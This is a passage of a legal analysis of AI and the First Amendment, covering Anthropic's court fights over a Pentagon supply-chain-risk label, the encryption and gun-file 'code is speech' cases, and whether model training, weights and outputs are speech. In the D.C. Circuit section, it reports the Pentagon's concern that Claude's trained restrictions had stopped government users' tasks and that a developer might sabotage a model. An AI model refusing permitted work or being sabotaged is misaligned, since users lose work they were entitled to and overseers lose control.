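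Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as well as to invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called it a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth then announced that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which on its face covered even a contractor's purely civilian work. The formal designation followed on March 3.

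The Pentagon relied on two statutes. The first, passed in 2010 and now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agencies a broader power to exclude suppliers of information technology. Challenges to exclusions under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, so Anthropic filed one case there and another in California on March 9.

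### The California ruling

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

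The government argued that a contract dispute is not speech. Lin rejected this, citing *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court refused to let officials avoid the First Amendment by saying they were targeting business practices. She found strong evidence of motive in the government's own documents. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk memo, had counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The posts by Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology.

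The government's security explanation had also changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. The government then argued that the company might secretly sabotage a future version. Lin found this argument hard to reconcile with an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying a deal was "very close". She also noted that the government was discussing cooperation with Anthropic on Mythos.

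Lin held that Anthropic had a right to notice and a chance to respond before the measures took effect, because nobody had shown a real emergency. She found the 2010 law a poor fit, since it addresses covert sabotage and Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Lin did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not developed that argument enough.

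### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, pointed to Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude, and to occasions when those restrictions had stopped government users' tasks. He also cited a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Lin had given that episode little weight because Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the measures began, that Anthropic did not object to the use.

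The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law without a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly and could hear Anthropic's objections afterward. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, and Hegseth had considered and rejected the company's response by June 3.

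On retaliation, the majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the reasoning. The Pentagon had given Anthropic contracts even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. It kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term. The majority gave little weight to Hegseth's insults because it thought such rhetoric a poor basis for judging whether an official's action is lawful.

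Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate", the key word in the 2018 law, alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it requires deliberate deception. She did not rule on the free-speech claim, so only two of the panel's three judges rejected it. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

### Why the courts reached different results

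Much of the difference comes from the statutes. The 2010 law concerns what "an adversary" might do to "subvert" a system, while the 2018 law covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition. The measures under review also differed. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott that reached private companies' civilian business, which went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to change suppliers. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain.

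The two courts do disagree about what caused the punishment. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had spoken out for years without being punished, so its new refusal must have been the cause. Lin reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated the same restrictions for two years, so the new publicity must have been the cause. Katsas better explains why the conflict began in early 2026, since Hegseth had just made "any lawful use" a requirement. But a contract dispute doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from private customers, or why Michael treated its press statements as a security risk. Lin's conclusion is therefore stronger for the sweeping measures, and the majority's is at least plausible for the narrow one.

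Neither ruling is likely to be final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would. Morse bases this prediction on the full court's reversal of three major rulings for the executive branch since 2018, a small but relevant sample.

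### One rule for everyone, or an order against one critic

Suppose Acme's chief executive publicly attacks the president's AI policy, and a week later the Commerce Department orders Acme to stop training. Acme could use the timing, any hostile posts by officials and the department's treatment of competitors as evidence of retaliation. If Congress instead paused every training run above 10²⁶ operations, Acme would have a weak argument for retaliation, because the pause would also stop developers that had praised the president.

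Courts are also less willing to look for hidden motives behind a statute. In *O'Brien*, the draft-card case, the Supreme Court held that an otherwise valid law is not unconstitutional just because some members of Congress might have wanted to silence protesters. With a general pause, the government would not have to explain why it had chosen one company. The pause would still have to satisfy the rest of the First Amendment, and Congress could not protect it from challenge by setting a threshold that only Acme's next model would cross.

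The D.C. Circuit's reasoning gives the government a possible defense of an order against one developer. If Acme refuses a request to delay its launch and then receives a stop order, officials could say they acted because of Acme's refusal, not its criticism. That defense should be weaker for a pause than it was for the Pentagon, because Katsas was deciding whether the government had to keep doing business with a supplier it distrusted, whereas a stop order would prevent Acme from working for anyone.

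Some stop orders have to name one company, because only one model has failed a test. The Pentagon's mistakes with Anthropic suggest how to make such an order easier to defend. The Pentagon's own rules called for a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He finished it three days after Hegseth announced the result. A regulator would do better to have officials with no part in any dispute test the company's model, run the same tests on competing models, and write down the findings before anyone announces a decision. If a competitor's model fails in the same way and stays on the market, the company named in the order will have good evidence that danger was not the real reason for it.

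## The encryption cases and what they decided about code

The closest precedents on whether training or releasing a model is speech come from the 1990s, when three men sued the government for requiring a license to publish encryption software online. The opinions are narrower than the common summary, "code is speech".

### Software on the munitions list

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government worried that hostile states, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their communications from American intelligence. Until late 1996 the State Department kept cryptographic software on the United States Munitions List, along with tanks and radar systems, so exporters needed a license to send it abroad.

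In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Export Administration later became BIS. Under the new rules, posting encryption software on the internet counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep it from leaving the country. Officials reviewed license applications case by case for consistency with national security and foreign policy. Unlike most other software, encryption software remained subject to the rules after publication. Printed code was generally exempt, so an author could mail a book of encryption code to Paris but needed a license to send the same code on a floppy disk.

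The lawsuits often depended on the difference between source code and object code. Source code is the text a programmer writes, in a language such as C. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the strings of 0s and 1s that a processor can run. In one of the cases, Harold Abelson, a professor at MIT, used an ancient method for finding square roots to show what source code can express. The method starts with a guess, divides the number by that guess, averages the guess and the result, and repeats the process with the average as the new guess. For the square root of 10, a first guess of 3 leads to 3.167 and then to 3.162, which is correct to three decimal places. Abelson wrote the method in a few lines of the language Lisp, which another programmer could read much like the English version, while few people could make sense of the object code.

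### Karn's diskette

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a license to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code for several encryption methods. The department said he did not. A week later he asked about a diskette containing the same code. The department classified the diskette as a "defense article", and Karn sued after it rejected his two appeals.

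In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Richey ruled for the government on every claim. The Arms Export Control Act barred him from reviewing the classification of Karn's diskette, but both sides agreed that the Act did not bar constitutional claims. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the source code on the diskette and its English comments. The government was restricting the diskette because it could help foreign intelligence targets hide their messages, not because of any idea it expressed, so Richey treated the rule as content-neutral and applied the test from *O'Brien*, the draft-card case.

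Karn argued that the restriction achieved nothing, since foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to examine that argument. He reasoned that the president had decided the spread of cryptographic products would harm the country, and that a court should not second-guess a foreign policy judgment. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently because, as Karn conceded, using the code from the book took more time and effort.

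The encryption rules moved to the U.S. Department of Commerce while Karn's appeal was pending, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court. Commerce still required a license to export the diskette and cited Richey's ruling as support. Karn's lawyers at the firm Venable (1998) were still pressing the First Amendment claim the following year, but no appeals court ever decided it.

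Richey's opinion binds no other judge, because he sat on a trial court. Government lawyers could still cite its deference to the president to defend an export order like the one against Anthropic. The opinion would help them less in defending a domestic licensing requirement, since Richey relied on the president's role in foreign affairs.

### Bernstein and the opinion that was withdrawn

The facts of Daniel Bernstein's case were more favorable. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he noticed that the export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that nobody can reverse. He devised a method called Snuffle that showed how to build an encryption system around such a function, partly to make a political point about a rule he considered absurd. He wanted to publish a paper on the method, less than four printed pages of source code, and a set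 of instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a license for all three, and dropped that requirement for the paper only after he sued.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. That December, she held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996) that the State Department's licensing requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. She reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997).

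In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Judges Fletcher, Bright and Nelson of the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without telling its user anything. Judge Fletcher, writing for the majority, replied that a computer can't run source code until someone compiles it, and that programmers write it partly for other people to read. She also rejected the idea that a text's useful function cancels out what it expresses. She wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to license what people say to them.

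Judge Betty Fletcher's holding in Bernstein v. Department of Justice covered source code "as employed by those in the field of cryptography". Bernstein had filed many statements from experts who used source code to explain and test ideas, much as economists use graphs. The government had offered no evidence to rebut them.

The panel did not decide whether object code was also protected, though secondary accounts differ on this. Fletcher wrote in a footnote that the panel expressed "no opinion regarding whether object code manifests" a close enough link to expression, because Snuffle involved no object code and the record had no evidence of expressive uses for it. The accounts may differ because the remedy freed object code from the license requirement anyway. Patel's order covered encryption software in general, and the panel left all of it in place because it could not separate the source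 code rules from the others without rewriting the regulations line by line.

Fletcher included a caveat that people who cite the case often omit: "We do not hold that all software is expressive." She thought much of it plainly was not. She also did not decide whether the rules were content-based. The licensing requirement failed because officials had unlimited discretion and the procedure lacked the safeguards the Constitution requires when speakers must ask permission.

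Judge Nelson dissented. He saw encryption source code as a tool for building an encryption machine, and thought that most people who export it want to give that tool to someone else. He accepted that Bernstein used code to express scientific ideas, and would have let him argue that the rules were invalid as applied to him. Judge Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but saw merit in Nelson's point about function, and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to review the case.

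In September 1999 Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, ordered a rehearing before a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, which Judge Fletcher had written. The rehearing never took place because the government changed its rules and the dispute became moot. Fletcher's opinion is the best-known one behind "code is speech," and lawyers can still cite its reasoning, but it has no legal force.

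### Junger's course website

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show students how computers work. He also worried that the export rules might keep him from admitting foreign students to his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted were subject to export controls. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, but would need a license to send it electronically if it contained controlled code.

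Judge James Gwin ruled against Junger in 1998, reasoning that people who export encryption code nearly always do so to transfer a capability rather than to communicate an idea. The Sixth Circuit reversed the ruling in April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

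Martin considered what encryption code does at a later step, when a court weighs the government's reasons for a restriction under intermediate scrutiny. He accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but said the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them. Richey had not asked for such proof, so the government would have found the same rule much harder to defend before Martin.

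Junger did not win an order against the rules. Commerce had amended them after the court heard argument, so Martin sent the case back for the trial judge to examine the new version. *Junger* is still binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, so a federal trial judge in Ohio would have to follow it if Acme sued there. It clearly covers the source code that Acme's engineers write and share with other programmers, but Martin had no reason to consider a file of weights.

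### How the dispute ended

The amended rules of January 2000 let people post publicly available encryption source code without a license if they notified the government. The Commerce Department kept its license requirement for some other encryption exports. The lawsuits were probably only one reason for the change, because software companies had complained for years that they were losing foreign customers because of the rules.

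Bernstein challenged the remaining rules, but the court dismissed his case in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce them against him. The Supreme Court never heard any of the three cases. The government had given up most of the restriction without a final ruling that it was unconstitutional, so it could defend a similar licensing requirement in the future. Legion's suit over Fable ended similarly, when the restriction disappeared before a judge could rule on it.

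### Corley and the DVD program

The next major case concerned copyright. Film studios encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could show them. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program called DeCSS that removed the encryption, in both source code and object code. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans trafficking in such tools. After a trial, Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered the defendants to stop posting the program and to stop linking to sites that had it.

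The Second Circuit (2001) upheld the order in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, but first took a broader view of speech than Fletcher had. It accepted evidence that experienced programmers can read even pure object code. The judges reasoned that a novel written in 0s and 1s would still be a novel. They also reasoned that instructions that need a computer can be speech, just as a recipe is speech even though the cook needs an oven. They focused on whether the instructions conveyed information to a person.

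The judges then explained why code may get less protection than a recipe. A recipe produces nothing until someone reads it, decides to follow it and does the work, but a program can produce its result after one click and make it available worldwide. They therefore treated code as a mixture of speech and function. The copyright law applied to DeCSS because of its function, making a computer unlock a DVD, so the court considered the law content-neutral and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny.

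The Second Circuit also quoted at length from Kaplan's account of the harm. Kaplan reasoned that a printed guide to picking locks does no damage until someone studies it and picks a lock, but once a program like DeCSS is online, people will copy it everywhere and some will certainly use it. He concluded that a court can treat publication itself as creating a serious risk of imminent harm. That argument would probably be the most useful one in these cases to a government trying to keep a dangerous file off the internet.

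*Corley* left room for some code to fall outside the First Amendment. A year earlier, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*, the same court had considered a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. Its sellers urged customers to obey "with no second-guessing", and the court held that the government could make them register as trading advisers. The *Corley* judges distinguished that case by the code's audience. They said that a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech, that a program's messages to its user may or may not be, and that code one programmer shows another can be.

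### The files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making gun parts and a single-shot plastic pistol, the Liberator, on a 3D printer. In 2013 the State Department told it to take files down because they might need an export license under the same munitions rules that had covered Karn's diskette. The company sued in 2015. The Fifth Circuit refused to block the restriction while the case continued, because it thought the risk to national security outweighed the harm to the company. It did not decide whether the files were speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (docket entry in Certpool, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*), and the federal government settled in 2018, agreeing to allow publication. The company had gone years without a ruling on its main argument, and Acme would run the same risk if it asked for a preliminary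 injunction against a national security order.

New Jersey then threatened to sue the company. In November 2018 the state made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey, except licensed gun manufacturers, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or certain gun parts. The challenge to that law moved for years between courts in Texas and New Jersey, which disagreed about where it should be heard.

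On February 12, 2026, a unanimous Third Circuit panel affirmed the dismissal of *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026), writing for the panel, agreed with the other appeals courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that judges may not assume it does. "Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent is simply not covered," she wrote. Anyone who wants protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Courts should consider the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what, if anything, it communicates.

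Krause rejected Martin's comparison with music because a musical score has no purely functional use. She borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, noting that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery, yet nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. She thought code was more like navigational charts, which courts have treated as products because pilots rely on them as they would on a compass.

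Defense Distributed lost because its complaint was too vague, not because the court decided that files for printing guns fall outside the First Amendment. The complaint listed various file formats but did not explain which files were design models, which were ready to load into a printer, or what ideas any of them conveyed. Some were plain text files about federal gun laws, which New Jersey's statute did not restrict. The trial judge had told the company what to add and given it a chance to amend, but the company stood by its original complaint. A better-drafted complaint about the same files might survive.

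The Richmond Journal of Law and Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) presents the decision as a new test and a new obstacle. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) also identifies some benefit for technology companies, because the Third Circuit agreed that code can be speech. How much they gain will depend on how expressive judges think their code is.

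In April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). The company's lawyers have asked the Supreme Court to take it (Blackman and Flores, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). They argue that Krause's ruling conflicts with *Junger*, under which a court considers function only after accepting that the code is speech. They also cite *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), where the D.C. Circuit observed that every appeals court to consider the question had treated writing and sharing code as speech, though the government had conceded the point. A federal judge in Florida has already adopted Krause's test.

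The conflict is real, but it may be smaller than the petition suggests. A programmer who posts source code in Ohio gets intermediate scrutiny without first having to prove that the code expresses something, as one in New Jersey must. But *Junger* concerned source code, and Krause noted that files for 3D printing may not fit neatly into either category, so the Sixth Circuit might also have found them difficult. A court can also accept that code is speech and still uphold a ban on publishing it, as in *Corley*.

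New Jersey at first waived its right to answer the petition, but the Court asked for a response, a sign that at least one justice wanted a closer look. The state filed its opposition on November 25, according to the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), and the petition was still pending on December 2. The petition also asks whether New Jersey should have returned the case to Texas, so the justices could take the case without deciding the question about code.

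### How far "code is speech" goes

Some code is speech when people use it to communicate with other people, but even then the government may restrict it if it has a good enough reason. Lawyers distinguish between coverage, which means that the First Amendment applies, and protection, which means that the speaker wins. Junger and Corley both established coverage, but neither got a restriction struck down. Bernstein got one struck down with a short, incomplete program he had written to make a scientific and political point. A company selling access to a finished product would have a harder case, and so might one publishing weights, which nobody writes by hand and hardly anyone can read.

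| Case | Court | What the government or court restricted | Was it speech? | Test | Who won | Binding today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Karn* (1996) | Federal trial court, Washington, D.C. | Exporting encryption source code on a diskette | Assumed, not decided | Intermediate scrutiny | Government | No |
| *Bernstein* (1996–97) | Federal trial court, Northern California | Publishing encryption source code | Yes | Prior restraint | Bernstein | No |
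| *Bernstein* (1999) | Ninth Circuit panel | Publishing encryption source code | Yes for cryptographers' source code; no opinion on object code | Prior restraint | Bernstein | No; opinion withdrawn |
| *Junger* (2000) | Sixth Circuit | Posting encryption source code online | Yes | Intermediate scrutiny, named but not applied | Junger on speech; no ruling on the amended rules | Yes, in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |
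| *Corley* (2001) | Second Circuit | Posting or linking to a program that unlocks DVDs | Yes, including object code | Intermediate scrutiny | Film studios | Yes, in Connecticut, New York and Vermont |
| *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016) | Fifth Circuit | Posting gun files online | Not decided | Balance of harms for a preliminary injunction | Government, which settled in 2018 | Yes, in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, but only on preliminary injunctions |
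| *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) | Third Circuit | Giving gun-printing files to unlicensed people in New Jersey | Company did not show that it was | None reached | New Jersey | Yes, in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the U.S. Virgin Islands; Supreme Court petition pending |

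## Whether training a model or sharing its weights is speech

The encryption cases settle much about whether a frontier developer's training code is speech, but little about whether the training run, the weights or the model's answers are. A court could treat them differently, so a developer might prove that its code is speech and still need a license to run it.

### The training code

Programmers write training code in ordinary programming languages, usually Python, and read one another's work. An engineer who posts a training script to show colleagues a faster method is doing what Junger wanted to do on his course website, so *Junger* covers her. Rozenshtein (2024), a leading skeptic on weights, limits his argument in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* to the weights and leaves aside the research and human-readable code behind them.

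The argument against protection is that Acme mostly uses its code to operate machines. A secret script that Acme runs on its own chips communicates nothing to another person, and the *Corley* court said that a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech. A licensing requirement for training runs would also restrict running the code, not publishing it, so Acme could still publish all of its code if the Commerce Department denied it a license. Protection for the code would matter much more if Congress made it illegal to publish a training method.

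### Training as editorial choice

The best argument that training is itself speech comes from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited the power of large social media companies to remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts. A majority also said that a company makes editorial choices, as a newspaper does, when it selects, ranks and labels posts for a feed, and that Texas could not override those choices to get a mix of views it preferred. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) concedes that the ruling did not strictly depend on this reasoning, but points out that the majority included it to guide the lower courts.

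Barthold applies the same reasoning to AI. A developer chooses which books, websites and forum posts go into the training data, and decides which answers to reward and which requests the model should refuse. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) gives the example of a model trained only on Fox News transcripts, which would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. NetChoice, the trade group that brought the *Moody* case, claims that every stage of AI development involves protected editorial judgment.

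One difficulty with comparing the choice of training data to editing is that readers of a newspaper or a feed see the items the editor picked. Nobody outside Acme sees its training data, which reaches the public only through its influence on the model's answers. A limit on computing power also wouldn't restrict which texts Acme chooses, since it could train a smaller model on the same ones. Paradis responds to this second point by comparing laws on a model's size to laws on the resolution of an image, which would burden expression without singling out any subject. By the same logic, a ban on books of more than a thousand pages would clearly raise a free-speech problem, even if authors could still choose every word. But the comparison assumes that a model resembles a book. If it is more like a printing plant, a limit on its size is ordinary industrial regulation.

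Courts sometimes protect the making of speech as well as the result. In *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010), the Ninth Circuit struck down a California city's ban on tattoo parlors, holding that the First Amendment protects the process and business of tattooing as well as the tattoo. The court had first decided that a tattoo is speech. Acme would likewise have to show that its weights or the model's answers are speech before it could claim protection for the training run.

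*Moody* also left questions about automation open. The majority said it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to users' behavior, without applying any standards of the company's own. Justice Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately. If people decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, she thought, the choice is theirs. She asked, without answering, whether a human being has "made an inherently expressive choice" when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets a language model work out which ones qualify. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, raised a similar doubt about AI systems whose decisions their own programmers cannot explain, so four justices treated the matter as open in 2024.

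Pretraining looks more like Barrett's second example. Software does most of the work of filtering a vast body of text, and the model learns patterns that no employee selected. Later training, in which staff decide how the model should behave, involves more human choice and gives a developer a better claim to First Amendment protection.

### Training on a written set of values

Some developers put those choices in writing. Anthropic published a new "constitution" for Claude in January 2026, and Barthold quotes OpenAI as saying that it tries to train its models on its "principles, policies and human values". In training based on such a document, the model drafts answers, people or another model grade them against the document, and the training program adjusts the weights to make higher-graded answers more likely.

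A developer could argue from *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023) that training a model is expression. Lorie Smith, a Colorado web designer, wanted to make wedding websites, but not for same-sex couples. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that Colorado could not compel her to make sites for those couples. It treated the planned sites as her own speech, although customers would pay for them and supply much of the content. A chatbot's answer also combines a customer's request with the developer's approach, so a government that ordered a developer to train in different values would arguably be dictating the developer's speech.

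The comparison has weak points. Colorado had agreed that Smith's designs were expressive, whereas Acme would have to prove that its training is. Smith would have created each site herself, while Acme's staff never see most of the model's answers. A typical license also would not require Acme to express anything. The comparison would be stronger if a regulator refused Acme a license until it rewrote its model's values, or if the Pentagon had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without its restrictions.

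xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, made a version of this argument in April 2026. It sued Colorado over a law that would require developers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The company called developing an AI model an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. It said complying would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model", as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

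Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that a magistrate judge paused enforcement of the Colorado law after both sides pointed out that legislators might replace it. The order did not address whether training is expressive. xAI has also challenged a California law on training-data transparency, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the case had reached the Ninth Circuit. That dispute is about what a developer must disclose, not whether it may train a model.

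### The claimed right to compute

Some opponents of AI regulation claim a broader "right to compute", which would protect the use of a computer whether or not that use produces speech. Montana enacted a version in 2025 that lets state and local governments restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test close to strict scrutiny. The law would not help Acme against a federal licensing requirement, because a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state one.

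In federal court, Acme would need to find the right in the Constitution, which does not mention computing. When a claimed liberty is not in the text, the Supreme Court usually asks whether it is "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". Acme would struggle to show that for a right to run 30,000 chips for three months.

The First Amendment gives Acme a better argument, because taking away the materials of speech can silence a speaker. In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special state tax on paper and ink. One newspaper company paid about two-thirds of it. Acme could compare its chips to ink and point out that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations also singles out a handful of companies. But the Court objected because Minnesota treated the press differently from other businesses, and it accepted that newspapers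 must pay ordinary taxes. A newspaper is also plainly a speaker, while Acme's chips might be predicting protein shapes. So the argument still depends on what the computing is for, and the supposed right adds little to it.

### The weights

Publishing weights seems closer to speech than training does, because one person gives a file to another. Rozenshtein objects that the recipient cannot read the file. He contrasts a toy model's source code, which anyone with basic Python can follow, with its weights, which are a list of numbers. A real model has billions of these numbers, and even skilled engineers have to run it or analyze it by computer to learn what it does. People mainly use weights to make a computer perform inference, the calculation that turns a prompt into an answer, so he considers them closer to object code than to source code.

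Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in 2024, adds that no human writes the weights either. The article applies the Supreme Court's test for symbolic conduct, such as displaying an altered flag, which asks whether someone intended to convey a particular message and whether viewers would probably understand it. It concludes that weights fail both parts. Mark and Scher also stress that people do not read weights and that weights do things. In *Securing the Weights* (2026), Trevino and Nikolich likewise classify sharing weights as conduct rather than speech. They draw on security research that treats weights as valuable operational assets that developers have to guard against theft and misuse.

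The Second Circuit extended First Amendment coverage to object code in *Corley*, so Rozenshtein overstates his case when he writes that courts have avoided treating it as protected expression. The court's reason still helps his argument. It covered object code because experienced programmers can read it, and few if any engineers can read a frontier model's weights that way.

Paradis answers that weights are data representing a large body of human writing, not instructions, and that the algorithms in an AI system do the calculating. Since the writing is speech and choosing it is editorial judgment, he sees no reason why encoding it should remove the protection. He also doubts that the law requires speech to be readable in its raw form, because a song on a compact disc is speech even though nobody can read the disc's pits. He limits the argument to language models and would treat a model of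 protein folding or the game of Go like other scientific data.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995) gives him some support. The Court let the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade exclude a group whose message they did not want to convey. It said that expression does not need a "narrow, succinctly articulable message" to be protected, since a Jackson Pollock painting is protected without one. That makes the test in the Lawfare article look too strict.

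The comparison with a compact disc is weaker once the disc is played. The player reproduces the song that the band recorded, whereas Acme's weights produce a poem, a lease summary or a laboratory protocol, depending on the request, and nobody at Acme composed any of them. Paradis concedes that a language model abstracts its data much further than a compressed file does, but thinks this should make no legal difference. It probably would make a difference under the Third Circuit's test in the gun-file case, which requires the publisher to show what the code communicates and to whom. Weights that did little except reproduce a banned book word for word could pass that test, but a general-purpose model would have more trouble.

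A publisher of weights might also rely on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court wrote that creating and sharing information is speech. Defense Distributed made this argument about its gun files, and Krause rejected it. She noted that the Court struck down Vermont's limit on selling pharmacy records because the state was targeting drug companies' marketing, and that the Court had assumed for the sake of argument that the records were a mere commodity.

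Rozenshtein accepts two exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, which would be symbolic speech with limited protection, like burning a draft card. A ban on sharing weights might also stop people from using a model to speak or learn, just as a ban on a video game's object code would stop them from playing the game. He thinks the second problem is usually small, because most people use models through the cloud and do not need the weights. But some people choose downloadable models because no company can watch what they do or cut them off, and the sudden loss of Fable in June 2026 strengthened their reason for doing so. They could argue that access to a company's servers is not an adequate substitute for having the weights.

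The strongest plaintiff would probably be a researcher who posts a small model's weights with a paper on how the model stores facts. Her colleagues would study the weights themselves, so she could show the kind of scientific exchange that helped Bernstein. A company that released a frontier model for customers to run would have much less evidence of such exchange. A Supreme Court victory for Defense Distributed might not help the company, because Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) ask in their petition whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", and the company would still have to prove that its weights are communicative.

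### The model's answers

A chatbot's answers are words that people read, so they resemble speech more than anything else a developer makes. It is harder to identify who has speech rights in them. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, agree that a program has no constitutional rights. They are still inclined to protect its output, partly because the developer helps to shape it but mainly because users have a right to read what they want, and many also use models for their own writing.

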